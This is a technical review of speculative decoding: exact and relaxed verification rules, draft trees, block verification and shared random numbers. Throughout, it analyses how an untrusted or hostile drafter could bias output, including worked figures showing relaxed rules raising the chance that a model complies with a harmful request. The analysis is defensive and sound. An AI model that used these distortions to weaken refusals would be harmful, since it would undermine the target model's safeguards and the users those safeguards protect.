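Under the sample-and-match rule, the verifier always emits its own draw from p, so the draft affects only whether the round continues. If the draft matches that draw, the verifier goes on to the next position, whose distribution it has already computed; otherwise the round ends. Lee and colleagues point out that the rule never requires evaluating the proposal's probability.

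If the draft is independent of the verifier's random numbers, sample-and-match and the point-mass rule behave identically: given any draft, both output each token y with probability p(y). They differ when the drafter can predict the random numbers. Under the point-mass rule, the same number can lead to different tokens depending on the draft. Under sample-and-match, the number determines the token before the draft is considered, so a drafter that predicts the number can only make more of its drafts match, which saves time and changes nothing else. An operator with an untrusted drafter therefore has no reason to prefer the point-mass rule.

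The implementation still has to tie each random number to a position in the text. A verifier might instead read numbers from a running stream and use up five per round, even when the round ends early. A drafter that can predict the stream could then choose whether the next position gets the second number or the sixth by making its first draft match or fail. The probability that at least one of those two numbers produces C is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the drafter can raise the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.36.

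### Sharing the random numbers

Since predicting the verifier's random numbers does no harm under this rule, the verifier can give them to the drafter. The best-known way to use them is Gumbel coupling, which Daliri and colleagues apply to speculative decoding.

For each position, the system generates one random number u_i between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary. The target computes −ln(u_i)/p_i for each token, where p_i is the probability it assigns to that token, and picks the token with the smallest result. Likelier tokens tend to get smaller results, and token i is picked with probability exactly p_i. The drafter uses the same u_i with its own probabilities q_i and picks the token with the smallest −ln(u_i)/q_i. A u_i close to 1 makes token i's result smaller in both calculations, so the target and drafter often pick the same token.

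Token j wins both races if it beats every other token in each of them. For each rival i, the two requirements reduce to the stricter one, which depends on the larger of p_i/p_j and q_i/q_j. The probability that the two winners match is therefore

the sum over tokens j of 1 / (the sum over tokens i of max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j)),

leaving out any token j that has zero probability under either model.

In the running example, A contributes 1/5, B contributes 1/3.33 and C contributes 1/6.5 to the probability that the drafter and target match. The total is 65.4 percent, close to the 70 percent of the accept-or-resample rule and about twice the 32 percent for independent draws. If the drafter and target have the same distribution, they always match.

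Daliri and colleagues prove that the match probability is at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between p and q. For the example's distance of 0.3, the bound is 0.54. They also give a short proof that no method can guarantee more if neither side has access to the other's distribution. The proof uses three distributions, each split evenly between two of three tokens, with a different token left out each time. Any two of them are at a distance of 1/2. When one token is drawn from each using the same random numbers, the three draws can't all be equal, because every token is impossible under one of the distributions. At most one of the three pairs can therefore match at a time, so some pair must match at most a third of the time, which equals the bound for a distance of 1/2, (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2).

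The coupling does better on real next-token distributions than in this worst case. Daliri and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model. For each query, they took the two models' distributions at 32 positions and ran the coupling 20,000 times on each pair. The match rate was often close to the overlap. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) likewise finds that Gumbel coupling performs about as well as the maximal coupling when generating images.

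The loss of speed from Daliri's method can be negligible. Rowan, Phan and Khisti (2025), in *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples*, timed it against standard speculative decoding, using a 7-billion-parameter target and a half-billion-parameter drafter. The two speeds were within one percent of each other on two sets of math and programming problems, and Daliri's method was 2.2 percent slower on a set of general reasoning questions. The number of tokens per target pass fell from 4.18 to 4.16 on the math problems and from 3.43 to 3.32 on the reasoning questions.

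Sharing random numbers helps more when the target's choices are more random. Shlomi and colleagues measured this on 100 programming problems with a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions in an order of its own instead of writing from left to right. At temperature 1, the model needed 58.5 passes per problem with shared random numbers and 58.6 without, because the sampled token was nearly always its top choice. At temperature 1.5, it needed 71.2 passes with sharing and 79.1 without. At temperature 2, it needed 187.2 with sharing, 257.5 with independent draws and 267 with no drafter, but it solved none of the problems.

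Shlomi and colleagues also prove that the draft may depend on the shared random numbers in any way, which is the result that matters most for an untrusted drafter. They put the numbers in a table with one row for each position in the text. Decoding without a drafter uses each row once, and the row is independent of everything that came before, so the text has the target's distribution, p. Once the whole table is fixed, the target's next token after any prefix is determined, as in greedy decoding. The verifier accepts the drafter's proposal if it matches that token, and otherwise emits that token itself. By induction, the system produces the same text with any drafter as with none. Because this holds for every table, the output distribution over random tables is also p.

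The drafter may read the table of random numbers but must not influence it. A drafter that supplied the numbers could choose ones that make C win, so the verifier has to generate the table and hand out copies.

### The same distribution and the same text

This proof shows that, for a fixed table, the text itself is unchanged, not just its distribution. Daliri and colleagues call this property drafter invariance, and the accept-or-resample rule doesn't have it.

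In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently. With a fixed seed, standard speculative decoding gave three different answers depending on whether it used no drafter, a 2-billion-parameter drafter or a 9-billion-parameter drafter. With Gumbel coupling, the answer was "Yes some NP-hard problems have efficient approximation algorithms" in all three cases. This is only one example, but the proof covers all other questions.

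Daliri and colleagues wanted this property for reproducible research, testing and debugging. It also makes an untrusted drafter much easier to audit. The operator can regenerate a finished text with the same table and no drafter, then compare the two versions token by token. Any mismatch not caused by rounding proves that something went wrong. The accept-or-resample rule allows only statistical tests, which can miss rare faults.

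Rowan and colleagues define a weaker property, conditional drafter invariance, under which the output distribution doesn't depend on which model wrote the drafts once the random numbers and the drafted tokens are fixed. Rules that use the drafter's probabilities don't have this property. The point-mass rule does, but a drafter that can predict u can still double the probability of C, as shown above. If the drafter may know the random numbers, the operator therefore needs the stronger property.

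### What each rule assumes

The table compares the rules. Its entries on trust combine the published proofs with the original calculations above. The acceptance rates are for a target of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a drafter that samples from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Every rule also depends on the verifier computing p correctly from the right prefix.

| Rule | Must the drafter report honestly? | Must the verifier's random numbers be unpredictable? | Acceptance rate | In the example |
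|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-resample, drafter draws the token | Yes | Yes | Overlap | 70% |
| Accept-or-resample, verifier draws from a q fixed beforehand | No | Yes | Overlap | 70% |
| Point-mass | No | Yes | p(x) for a proposed token x | 32% |
| Sample-and-match, independent draws | No | No, if each position has its own random number | p(x) for a proposed token x | 32% |
| Sample-and-match, Gumbel coupling | No | No, if the verifier generates the table and each position has its own row | At least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) | 65% |

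## Verifying blocks and trees of candidate tokens

The rules so far offer the target one draft token per position, so a rejection discards every token drafted after it. Drafting further ahead helps little, since with an acceptance rate of 0.7, a sixth draft token adds only 0.7^6, or about 0.12, to the expected number of tokens per round. In the running example, a second candidate for the first position adds 0.15 (calculated below) and needs about as much checking. Many systems therefore draft a tree, in which a position can have several candidates and each candidate can have its own continuations.

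*Where Draft Trees Lose Target Mass* (2026) divides such a system into a drafter that proposes tokens and scores, a tree builder that decides which tokens to keep, and a verifier. The tree builder is the new part, and it can change the output distribution even if the drafter and verifier both work correctly.

### Scoring a tree in one pass

Suppose the text so far is "The cat", and the drafter suggests two continuations, "sat on" and "slept all". The system puts all four draft tokens into the target's input. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token's calculation uses other tokens through a step called attention, and a mask controls which ones. The tree mask limits each token to the text so far and its own ancestors in the tree, so the calculation for "all" includes "slept" but not "sat" or "on". At each node, the target produces the same distribution as it would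 if its input contained only the text so far and the path to that node.

The mask doesn't work for recurrent layers, which compress the text into a running state that every token changes. *Trees from Marginals* derives a separate method for one such layer, used in the Qwen3.6 models, and reports a 4.08x speedup over ordinary decoding.

Checking a tree of candidate tokens adds little time only while the hardware has spare capacity. *TreeSpark* (Zhou, Wang and Wang, 2026) timed these checks on a 4-billion-parameter target model. With up to four texts running at once, checking 56 tokens per text took about as long as checking one token per text. With 64 texts, it took 7.3 times as long as checking one token per text. With 16 texts and sampling, none of the trees tested was faster than a single chain of draft tokens.

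### Trying siblings in order

Candidates for the same position are called siblings. *SpecTr* (Sun, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) shows that running the accept-or-resample test on each sibling in turn until one passes can change the output distribution. Suppose the target is a fair coin and the drafter always proposes heads. Each proposal passes half the time, so with four siblings, heads comes out at least 15 times in 16.

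*SpecInfer* (2023), which introduced token trees, gives an exact alternative, now usually called recursive rejection:

1. The system tests the first sibling against p, as usual.
2. After a rejection, it subtracts the proposal distribution from p, keeps the positive part and rescales it. This residual becomes the new target.
3. It tests the next sibling against the new target, and subtracts again if that one fails.
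4. If every sibling fails, it draws a token from the last residual.

With the coin, the residual after one rejection is all tails, so the other siblings fail and heads comes out half the time.

The proof reuses the one-token proof. After the first rejection, the output must follow the residual distribution. With only one candidate, the system samples from the residual directly. With more, it tests the next sibling in another accept-or-resample round with the residual as the target, and the one-token proof shows that this round's output follows the residual exactly. If the system tested the second sibling against the original p instead, the output after a rejection would follow p. This is the same double counting as redrawing the replacement from p, and it gives the same wrong probabilities in the running example (0.35, 0.39 and 0.26).

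The siblings can be drawn with or without replacement. With the earlier target of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and drafter of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the system rejects the first sibling 30 percent of the time. The rejected sibling is always B, and the residual distribution then puts all its probability on A. With replacement, the second sibling is A with probability 0.2, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76 percent. Without replacement, the drafter can't propose B again, so it proposes A or C with probability 0.5 each, and the rate rises to 85 percent. The verifier must use these rescaled probabilities when it tests the second sibling, because the drafter sampled from them.

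Duplicate siblings can reduce the number of tokens generated per target pass. An early version of *TreeSpark* drew siblings with replacement and generated 2.10 tokens per pass, compared with 4.94 for a single chain with the same number of draft tokens. The final version draws without replacement and accepts 15 to 25 percent more draft tokens per round than the chain.

### The best possible rule and its cost

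Recursive rejection is exact, but it accepts less often than an exact rule could. Sun and colleagues treat the choice of rule as an optimal transport problem. A rule assigns a probability to every combination of siblings and output token. The siblings must keep the drafter's distribution, and the output must have distribution p. The best such rule is the one whose output is most often one of the siblings.

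This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. With V tokens in the vocabulary and k siblings, it has V^(k+1) variables, which is 125 trillion for 50,000 tokens and two siblings. The best algorithms that Sun and colleagues knew of took time exponential in k.

Their approximation, K-SEQ, accepts each sibling with probability min(1, p(x)/(r q(x))), where r is between 1 and k. It sets r just large enough that no token is accepted more often than its target probability allows, then supplies the remaining probability with one final draw. K-SEQ's acceptance rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, eight drafts of eight tokens each gave a 2.13-times speedup over ordinary decoding. Sun and colleagues compare this with 1.56 times for one draft of eight tokens, a gain of about 37 percent. However, one draft of four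 tokens reached 1.67 times, and the gain over that better baseline is about 28 percent.

This drawback largely disappears if only one sibling is random. *UniVer* describes a method called Greedy that keeps the drafter's top choices as fixed candidates and samples only the last candidate from the remaining tokens. In the running example, B is fixed and the other candidate is A or C with probability 0.5 each. If A is drawn, the system always accepts it. If C is drawn, the system accepts it with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and otherwise outputs B. The output is always one of the two candidates, and the output probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

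The table gives the acceptance rates in the running example, calculated from the published rules.

| Candidates | Rule | Output is a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | Accept-or-resample | 70% |
| Two independent draws | Sample-and-match | 50% |
| Two independent draws | Recursive rejection | 76% |
| Two independent draws | K-SEQ | 79% |
| Two independent draws | Best possible exact rule | 86% |
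| Two draws without replacement | Recursive rejection | 85% |
| B fixed, the other drawn | Greedy | 100% |

The differences are smaller on real models. With a 7-billion-parameter target and a tree five levels deep, *UniVer* reports 3.06 tokens per round for recursive rejection without replacement and 3.21 for Greedy.

### Top choices are not samples

The drafter's most likely tokens tend to make a better tree than random ones, but recursive rejection requires each sibling to be a random draw from the distribution used in its test. If the tree builder picks the top k tokens and the verifier applies recursive rejection with their softmax probabilities, the output distribution is wrong, even though the system still runs and the text looks reasonable.

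The bias can be worst when the drafter is good. Suppose the drafter matches the target exactly, with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first candidate is always A, the most likely token, and the ratio p(A)/q(A) is 1, so the system always accepts it. The result is greedy decoding instead of sampling, with a total variation distance of 0.5 from the target.

Zhou, Wang and Wang measured the bias at one position where the target's probabilities were widely spread. Over 300 trials, top-k candidates with recursive rejection gave a total variation distance of 0.462 from the target. One token with a target probability of 34 percent came out only 6 percent of the time. Their own sampled tree gave 0.047, and sampling directly from the target gave 0.066, which reflects chance alone. They chose this position to make the bias visible, so 0.46 is not typical. The test also has too few trials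 to detect a bias of a few percent, so the claim that their own tree is unbiased depends on the proof.

That proof still holds if the tree adapts to the text. The builder can use the tokens it has already drawn to choose which node to extend, since this only determines which valid series of draws continues. But it must decide to add a node before it sees that node's token, and it can't discard or reorder draws because of their values. A builder that samples ten tokens and keeps the four most likely breaks the rule against discarding draws, even if it sampled all ten correctly.

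*RheoSampling* (Hu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how easily this goes wrong. A drafter gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The builder keeps A, samples one of the other two (B with probability 0.6, C with 0.4), and adds the last token as a filler. It then gives the sampled token a fixed score of 0.25, scores the others by their drafter probabilities, and keeps the best two. If B is sampled, it survives because the filler C scores only 0.2, but if C is sampled, it is pruned because the filler B scores 0.3. A sampled token that survives is therefore always B, but the verifier tests it as if B had been sampled with a probability of only 0.6. If the target's distribution is the same as the drafter's, the probability of C in the output falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and that of B rises from 0.3 to 0.42.

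A score of 0.5 fixes the problem because the sampled token then outranks the filler in either case. In general, the builder must set the score before the draw and make it at least as high as the drafter's probability for the most likely token after the fixed ones. Hu and colleagues prove that their method is then exact, even though the sampled tokens affect the scores of everything below them in the tree. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using only top choices gave 5.04 accepted tokens per round and a speedup of 2.84 times, and their method raised these to 5.25 tokens and 2.93 times.

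### Why EAGLE's trees can be exact

EAGLE is a family of drafters that attach a small module to the target model and reuse the target's internal calculations. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) describes it as the most widely deployed family. Newer versions take the top few continuations of each node, score each path by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, expand the best paths and prune the result to a fixed size, by default 60 tokens. This procedure is deterministic, so none of the candidates is a random sample.

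A different test preserves the target distribution on the same tree that recursive rejection would bias. According to Hu and colleagues, EAGLE's verification treats each candidate as if the drafter had proposed it with probability 1, as in the point-mass rule. The system applies that rule to the candidates in turn, removing each rejected one from the target's distribution and renormalizing before the next test. Suppose the tree offers B and then A in the running example. The system accepts B with probability 0.3. If it rejects B, A's probability becomes 0.5/0.7, so the overall probability of outputting A is 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5. The remaining probability, 0.2, goes to C.

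Liu and colleagues prove exactness in two sentences by viewing the same process as sample-and-match. The target draws its own token, and the round continues if that token is in the tree. The acceptance rate is the total target probability of the candidates, which is 80 percent for B and A but 50 percent for B and C. Even a perfect drafter can't reach 100 percent if the target might draw a token outside the tree. RheoSampling and Greedy reduce this shortfall by adding one random candidate.

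As *Sequoia* (2024) notes, sample-and-match is exact no matter how the tree was generated, so the tree can depend on the target's calculations in earlier rounds. *Understanding Target Probability Reuse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses saved target probabilities to choose candidates, but warns that drawing the output directly from probabilities saved for a different position can change the distribution. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) instead generates the verifier's random numbers in advance and builds the tree around the tokens those numbers make more likely to be sampled. This is safe under sample-and-match but not under the point-mass rule.

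Under greedy decoding, every output token is the target model's top choice, so the candidate tree cannot change the text. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) proves this for any candidate tree and reports identical text on all 60 prompts it checked with 32-bit arithmetic.

### Judging a block as a whole

Trees can get more draft tokens accepted by adding candidates at each position. Another way is to verify several positions together. Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues illustrate this with a two-token vocabulary in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024). At every position, the target model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, while the drafter gives A 2/3 and B 1/3.

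When the draft is AB, the token-by-token rule rejects A half the time because the drafter proposes it too often. But the drafter also proposes B too rarely, and the two errors cancel. Both models give the sequence AB a probability of 2/9, so there is no need to reject it.

Block verification keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. At each draft token, it multiplies the ratio by p(x)/q(x) and caps the result at 1. For the draft AB, the ratio falls to 1/2 after A and returns to 1 after B. The ratio is the probability that the system keeps the draft at least up to that token. The system tests every prefix of the draft, keeps the longest one that passes, and draws the next token from an adjusted residual. To compute this residual, it multiplies p by the running ratio, subtracts q, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

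| Draft | Chance of this draft | Mean tokens accepted, token by token | Mean tokens accepted, block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4/9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AB | 2/9 | 1 | 2 |
| BA | 2/9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| BB | 1/9 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.11 | 1.22 |

The block rule accepts AA less often, which compensates for accepting AB every time. The first token is A if the draft is AB (probability 2/9) or if the system accepts AA (a quarter of 4/9, or 1/9). These add up to 1/3, the required probability.

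A rule with access to both models' probabilities for every two-token sequence could accept 1.33 tokens on average, but the target computes probabilities only along the drafted path. Sun and colleagues prove that, with this limited information, no exact rule that fits into the standard drafting loop generates more tokens on average than block verification. Across eight datasets, block verification generated about 7 to 10 percent more tokens per target pass than token-by-token verification and was 5 to 8 percent faster.

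*Overcoming Joint Intractability with Lossless Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts at the end of the draft, steps backward until a prefix passes, then resamples one token. Sometimes the target gives a drafted prefix more probability than the drafter does, and resampling after that prefix can't supply all the missing probability. The method makes up the shortfall one level higher, using branches that the drafter proposes too often. The paper proves that the surpluses and shortfalls balance, and reports an average speed gain of 6.7 percent. For a single drafted chain in the standard loop, the optimality proof for block verification implies that this method can't generate more tokens on average than block verification does. Its main attraction is that it also works with several drafts, and adding it to EAGLE-3 gave a gain of over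 12 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also state in passing that EAGLE always accepts the first draft token, which would make the method inexact. This claim conflicts with the proof by Liu's team and with Hu and colleagues' account of EAGLE's verification, so operators should check which rule their version applies.

### Joint verification on trees

Traversal verification extends the block rule to trees. It works from the leaves toward the root, using recursive rejection among siblings. *UniVer* replaces recursive rejection with the Greedy method to coordinate siblings and successive positions together. It first passes acceptance probabilities down from the root, then checks the nodes from the leaves upward.

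Its exactness proof applies to any rule that uses the same bottom-up check and meets two conditions. First, when averaged over the drafter's random choices of a node's children, the probability that the system assigns to each possible next token must equal the probability of keeping the node times the token's target probability. Second, given the path to the node and its acceptance probability, the choice of children must not depend on other branches of the tree.

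On the five-level tree mentioned earlier, recursive rejection generated 3.06 tokens per round, traversal verification 3.13, Greedy 3.21 and UniVer 3.29. UniVer ran at 72.2 tokens per second and recursive rejection at 67.5. The differences shrink when the target is more certain. At a temperature of 0.3, recursive rejection generated 3.34 tokens per round and the other three each generated 3.39.

### Which combinations are exact

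Whether a scheme preserves the output distribution exactly depends on the combination of candidates and verification rule, so the table lists them in pairs. As with a single draft, every scheme that tests sampled candidates against q also requires that the candidates really be drawn from the distribution the drafter reports.

| Scheme | How candidates are chosen | Matching rule | Exact? | What breaks it |
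|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive rejection (SpecInfer, TreeSpark) | Random draws, with or without replacement | Test against the remaining target; subtract the proposal distribution after each rejection | Yes | Discarding or reordering draws because of their values |
| K-SEQ (SpecTr) | Independent draws from q | Accept with probability min(1, p(x)/(r q(x))) | Yes | Choosing r too small, or draws that aren't independent |
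| Top-k with recursive rejection | Drafter's top choices | Same as recursive rejection | No | The candidates aren't random draws |
| EAGLE-style tree | Drafter's top choices, pruned by score | Treat each candidate as certain, or sample and match | Yes | Using the drafter's softmax probabilities in the test |
| RheoSampling | Top choices and one random draw | Test the random draw first, then treat the others as certain | Yes | A score that lets the drawn token's value decide whether it survives |
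| Block and hierarchical verification | One sampled chain | Joint probability of the drafted tokens | Yes | A wrong q at any position in the chain |
| UniVer | Top choices and one random draw at each node | Joint probability, coordinated among siblings | Yes | Choosing a node's children based on other branches |

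## Relaxed acceptance rules and the distributions they produce

Exact rules can accept only a limited share of drafts. Relaxed rules gain more speed by accepting tokens that an exact rule would reject, which changes the output distribution. Some of these rules limit how much more likely a token can become, while under others the increase depends on the drafter.

Any rule for a single draft token has two parts. One is the acceptance probability a(x) for a drafted token x. The other is the recovery distribution r, from which the system draws after a rejection. If the drafter samples from q, then

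output(x) = q(x) × a(x) + R × r(x),

where R is the overall chance of a rejection, the sum of q(v) × (1 − a(v)) over all tokens v. The accept-or-resample rule chooses a and r so that this sum equals p(x). Relaxed rules change a, and some also change r.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the next token can start a refusal, a compliant answer or something else. The target gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and the drafter gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.25, so the exact rule rejects three quarters of the drafts. Only "refuse" has a higher probability under the target than under the drafter, so every replacement is a refusal. The outputs below are calculated from the published rules and listed in the order refuse, comply, other.

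### Accepting anything in an allowed set

Typical acceptance comes from Medusa, a system that adds extra prediction heads to the target model to draft future tokens. The rule accepts a drafted token x if p(x), the target's probability for x, is above the smaller of ε and δe^(−H). ε and δ are settings, and H is the entropy of the target's distribution, the sum of −p(v) ln p(v) over all tokens v. Entropy is high when the target spreads its probability over many tokens, so the threshold falls when many continuations are plausible.

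In the example, H is 0.50 and e^(−H) is 0.61. With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.3, δe^(−H) is 0.18, so the threshold is the smaller value, 0.09. "Refuse" and "comply" pass, and "other" fails.

The test treats a token with a probability of 12 percent the same as one with 85 percent, so the drafter's probabilities determine how often each allowed token appears. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* shows that if the system redraws from the drafter until a token passes, the output follows the drafter's distribution restricted to the allowed set and rescaled. Here that distribution is (0.11, 0.89, 0), so the system complies 89 percent of the time, although the target alone would refuse 85 percent of the time. If the system instead replaces a rejected draft with the target's top token, the output distribution is (0.2, 0.8, 0).

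The rule still has a ratio cap. Every allowed token has a target probability of at least the threshold, and no output probability can exceed 1, so no token can become more than 1/0.09, or about 11, times as likely. A drafter that always proposes "comply" makes it 1/0.12, or 8.3, times as likely. The cap holds even if the drafter reports q incorrectly, because the test never uses q. But the cap varies by position. If the target spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, e^(−H) is 0.001, the threshold is 0.0003 and the cap is about 3,300.

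A better drafter reduces the distortion only if it samples its proposals. If the drafter in the example had the target's distribution, sampled drafts would give (0.876, 0.124, 0), which is the target's distribution without "other". If it always proposed its top choice instead, the output would be a refusal every time. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* proves that, for this reason, the distortion disappears in ordinary speculative decoding as the drafter approaches the target, but not with EAGLE's trees of top choices.

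Another family of rules comes from cascades, in which a small model handles easy inputs and passes hard ones to a large model. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) combines cascades with speculative decoding. The target model checks drafts in parallel, and a cascade rule decides which model's distribution to follow. The paper's token-specific rule, SpecCascade, accepts a draft token if the target model gives it at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.085, and "comply" passes again.

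*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* gives SpecCascade the same output formula as typical acceptance, with the drafter's distribution rescaled over the allowed set. The original SpecCascade paper instead adds the rejected probability back in the target's proportions, which gives (0.185, 0.812, 0.003), so "other" becomes rare but not impossible. The cap is again one over the threshold. With a fraction of 0.5, only "refuse" passes and the output is (0.865, 0.108, 0.027), which complies slightly less often than the target. How dangerous an allowed set is therefore depends on whether the threshold lets the harmful token in.

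Other rules from the same paper choose between the two models' whole distributions. One follows the drafter unless the drafter's highest probability is below the target's highest probability minus a margin. In the example, the drafter's highest probability is 0.80 and the target's is 0.85. A margin of 0.04 therefore gives the target's distribution, while a margin of 0.05 gives the drafter's, which raises the chance of complying from 12 to 80 percent. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule can accept a poor token merely because the drafter's distribution is more peaked than the target's. A hostile drafter could exploit this by putting nearly all its probability on a particular token. These rules have no ratio cap based on p, and neither does a variant of the token-specific rule that compares the threshold with q(x) instead of p(x).

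*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) analyzes two relaxed versions of greedy decoding. The multiplicative version, used in TensorRT-LLM, a program for running language models, accepts a draft if its target probability exceeds a fixed fraction of the top token's. The additive version accepts a draft if its target probability is within a fixed margin of the top token's. Neither version has a finite cap relative to strict greedy decoding, because strict greedy decoding never outputs the second choice. Relative to the target's unadjusted probabilities, the multiplicative version has a cap of one over its threshold, but the additive version has no useful cap when the target is uncertain. With a margin of 0.3, for example, every token passes if the top token's probability is 0.3 or less.

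### Lenience

Leviathan and colleagues proposed a relaxed rule that still compares p and q. It accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/(l q(x))), where the lenience factor l is between 0 and 1. Setting l to 1 gives the exact rule, and lowering l raises the acceptance rate.

With l = 0.5, the system accepts every refusal, 30 percent of the "comply" drafts and 60 percent of the "other" drafts. The accepted drafts contribute probabilities of 0.1, 0.24 and 0.06. The remaining 0.6 goes to the residual distribution, which is all "refuse". The output distribution is therefore (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), and the probability of complying has exactly doubled.

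*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* derives the output for the general case:

- If q(x) is at most p(x), the output probability is between the two.
- If q(x) is between p(x) and p(x)/l, it is q(x).
- If q(x) is higher than that, it is p(x)/l.

No token therefore becomes more than 1/l times as likely, whatever distribution the drafter samples from.

This cap depends on the recovery distribution. If the system drew replacements from p instead of the residual, the output would be (0.61, 0.312, 0.078), and "comply" would be 2.6 times as likely as under the target. The accepted drafts alone give "comply" twice its target probability, which is the cap, and the replacements add another 0.6 times the target probability.

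Narasimhan and colleagues describe a later version by Tran-Thien that adds a second parameter, b. It draws replacements from the positive part of p/b − q, rescaled to sum to one. If b is chosen so that the output probabilities sum to one, the output probability of x is the larger of min(q(x), p(x)/l) and p(x)/b. The cap is still 1/l. A common shortcut sets b to 1, which gives the ordinary residual.

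The second parameter makes no difference in the refusal example, because only one token needs replacements. Suppose instead that the target's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the drafter's are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and l is 0.5. The shortcut gives (0.38, 0.22, 0.40). With b = 4/3, the output is (0.375, 0.225, 0.40), which keeps the target's 5-to-3 ratio between the first two tokens. Both outputs are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target.

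*Hibana* (Emara, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines lenience with an allowed set in a system for running models on local machines. An eligible draft token passes with probability min(1, e^s × p(x)/q(x)), where s is a setting, and any other draft token gets the exact test. In the default fast mode, s is 0.5, which corresponds to a lenience factor of about 0.61. A token is eligible if it is one of the target's two most likely and its logit is within 1.0 of the top token's, which at temperature 1 means it has at least 37 percent of the top token's probability. "Comply" has only 14 percent of the probability of "refuse", so it isn't eligible, and the output in the example follows the target's distribution exactly.

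Emara and colleagues prove that no token becomes more than e^s times as likely as under the target model, or about 1.65 times at the default setting. Their proof has two cases. If the drafter proposes a token at least as often as the target would, the residual gives it zero probability, so it can be output only through acceptance, with probability at most e^s × p(x). If the drafter proposes it less often, the system always accepts it when drafted and sometimes also outputs it as a replacement for a rejected token. The relaxed rule rejects no more often than the exact rule, so it adds no more replacements, and the token's probability stays at or below p(x). The same argument with 1/l in place of e^s proves the cap for lenience. It also shows that a token outside the eligible set can't become more likely.

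Both caps, like the exact rule, depend on the drafter reporting q honestly. An operator can remove this dependence in the same two ways as before. In one, the verifier draws the proposal from a q that the drafter has already sent, so the cap of 1/l holds for any q, including one chosen maliciously.

The other is to treat every draft as certain, as in the point-mass rule. The system then accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/l) and otherwise draws from the target's distribution with x removed. It outputs x with probability at most p(x)/l. It outputs any other token y with probability at most p(y), because it draws a replacement no more often than the point-mass rule does. If the drafter always proposes "comply" and l is 0.5, the output distribution is (0.734, 0.24, 0.026). The drafter can at most double the chance of complying, whatever q it reports, provided it can't predict the verifier's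 random numbers. *Hibana* uses this form for drafters that always propose a single token, though its purpose is speed.

### Mixtures, allowances and judges

A mixture rule replaces the reference distribution p in the exact procedure with wp + (1 − w)q, where w is between 0 and 1. The accept-or-resample proof applies to any reference distribution, so the output distribution is exactly this mixture. The recovery distribution is still the ordinary residual, because subtracting q from the mixture leaves w(p − q), and rescaling removes the w. With w = 1/2, the output distribution in the example is (0.475, 0.46, 0.065).

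The mixture multiplies a token's target probability by w + (1 − w) × q(x)/p(x), which has no upper bound as p(x) approaches zero. In this example, "Comply" becomes 3.8 times as likely. If a drafter put all its probability on a token with a target probability of one in a billion, an equal mixture would output that token half the time. Having the verifier draw the proposals wouldn't help, because the rule itself gives the drafter's distribution half the weight.

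A fixed weight applies equally to harmless and harmful disagreements. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two math problems in which the system accepts words that the target would not have chosen. One solution still reaches the right answer, and the other does not. The paper's method uses a small neural network that sets a new weight at each position, trained by reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct final answer and another for a high acceptance rate. The output at each position is still a mixture, so it has no cap. The network's inputs include the drafter's internal state, which could give a hostile drafter some influence over its own weight.

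Fuzzy speculative decoding uses a weight of either 0 or 1. When the divergence between the draft distribution q and the target distribution p is below a threshold, it accepts every draft token, so the output follows q. Otherwise, it redraws from the target, so the output follows p. A small divergence limits how often the output departs from the target, but it doesn't limit how much more likely a rare token can become.

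An additive allowance adds the same amount, e, to every token's target probability in the acceptance test, so that x passes with probability min(1, (p(x) + e)/q(x)). Yin and colleagues use this form in their experiments. With e = 0.1 and the ordinary residual, the output distribution in the example is (0.68, 0.22, 0.10). "Comply" becomes 1.8 times as likely as under the target, less than with a lenience of 0.5, but "other" becomes 3.3 times as likely. The ratio of output probability to target probability can reach 1 + e/p(x), which is largest for the tokens least likely under the target. A token with a target probability of one in a million could reach an output probability of 10 percent.

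Judge rules add a trained model that decides which disagreements matter. The system runs the exact test first, and the judge can then accept drafts that fail it. According to the derivation in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, a token that the drafter proposes too often has output probability q(x) if the judge approves it and p(x) if not. If the judge approves "comply" but not "other", the output distribution is (0.17, 0.80, 0.03). If it approves neither, the output distribution is the target's.

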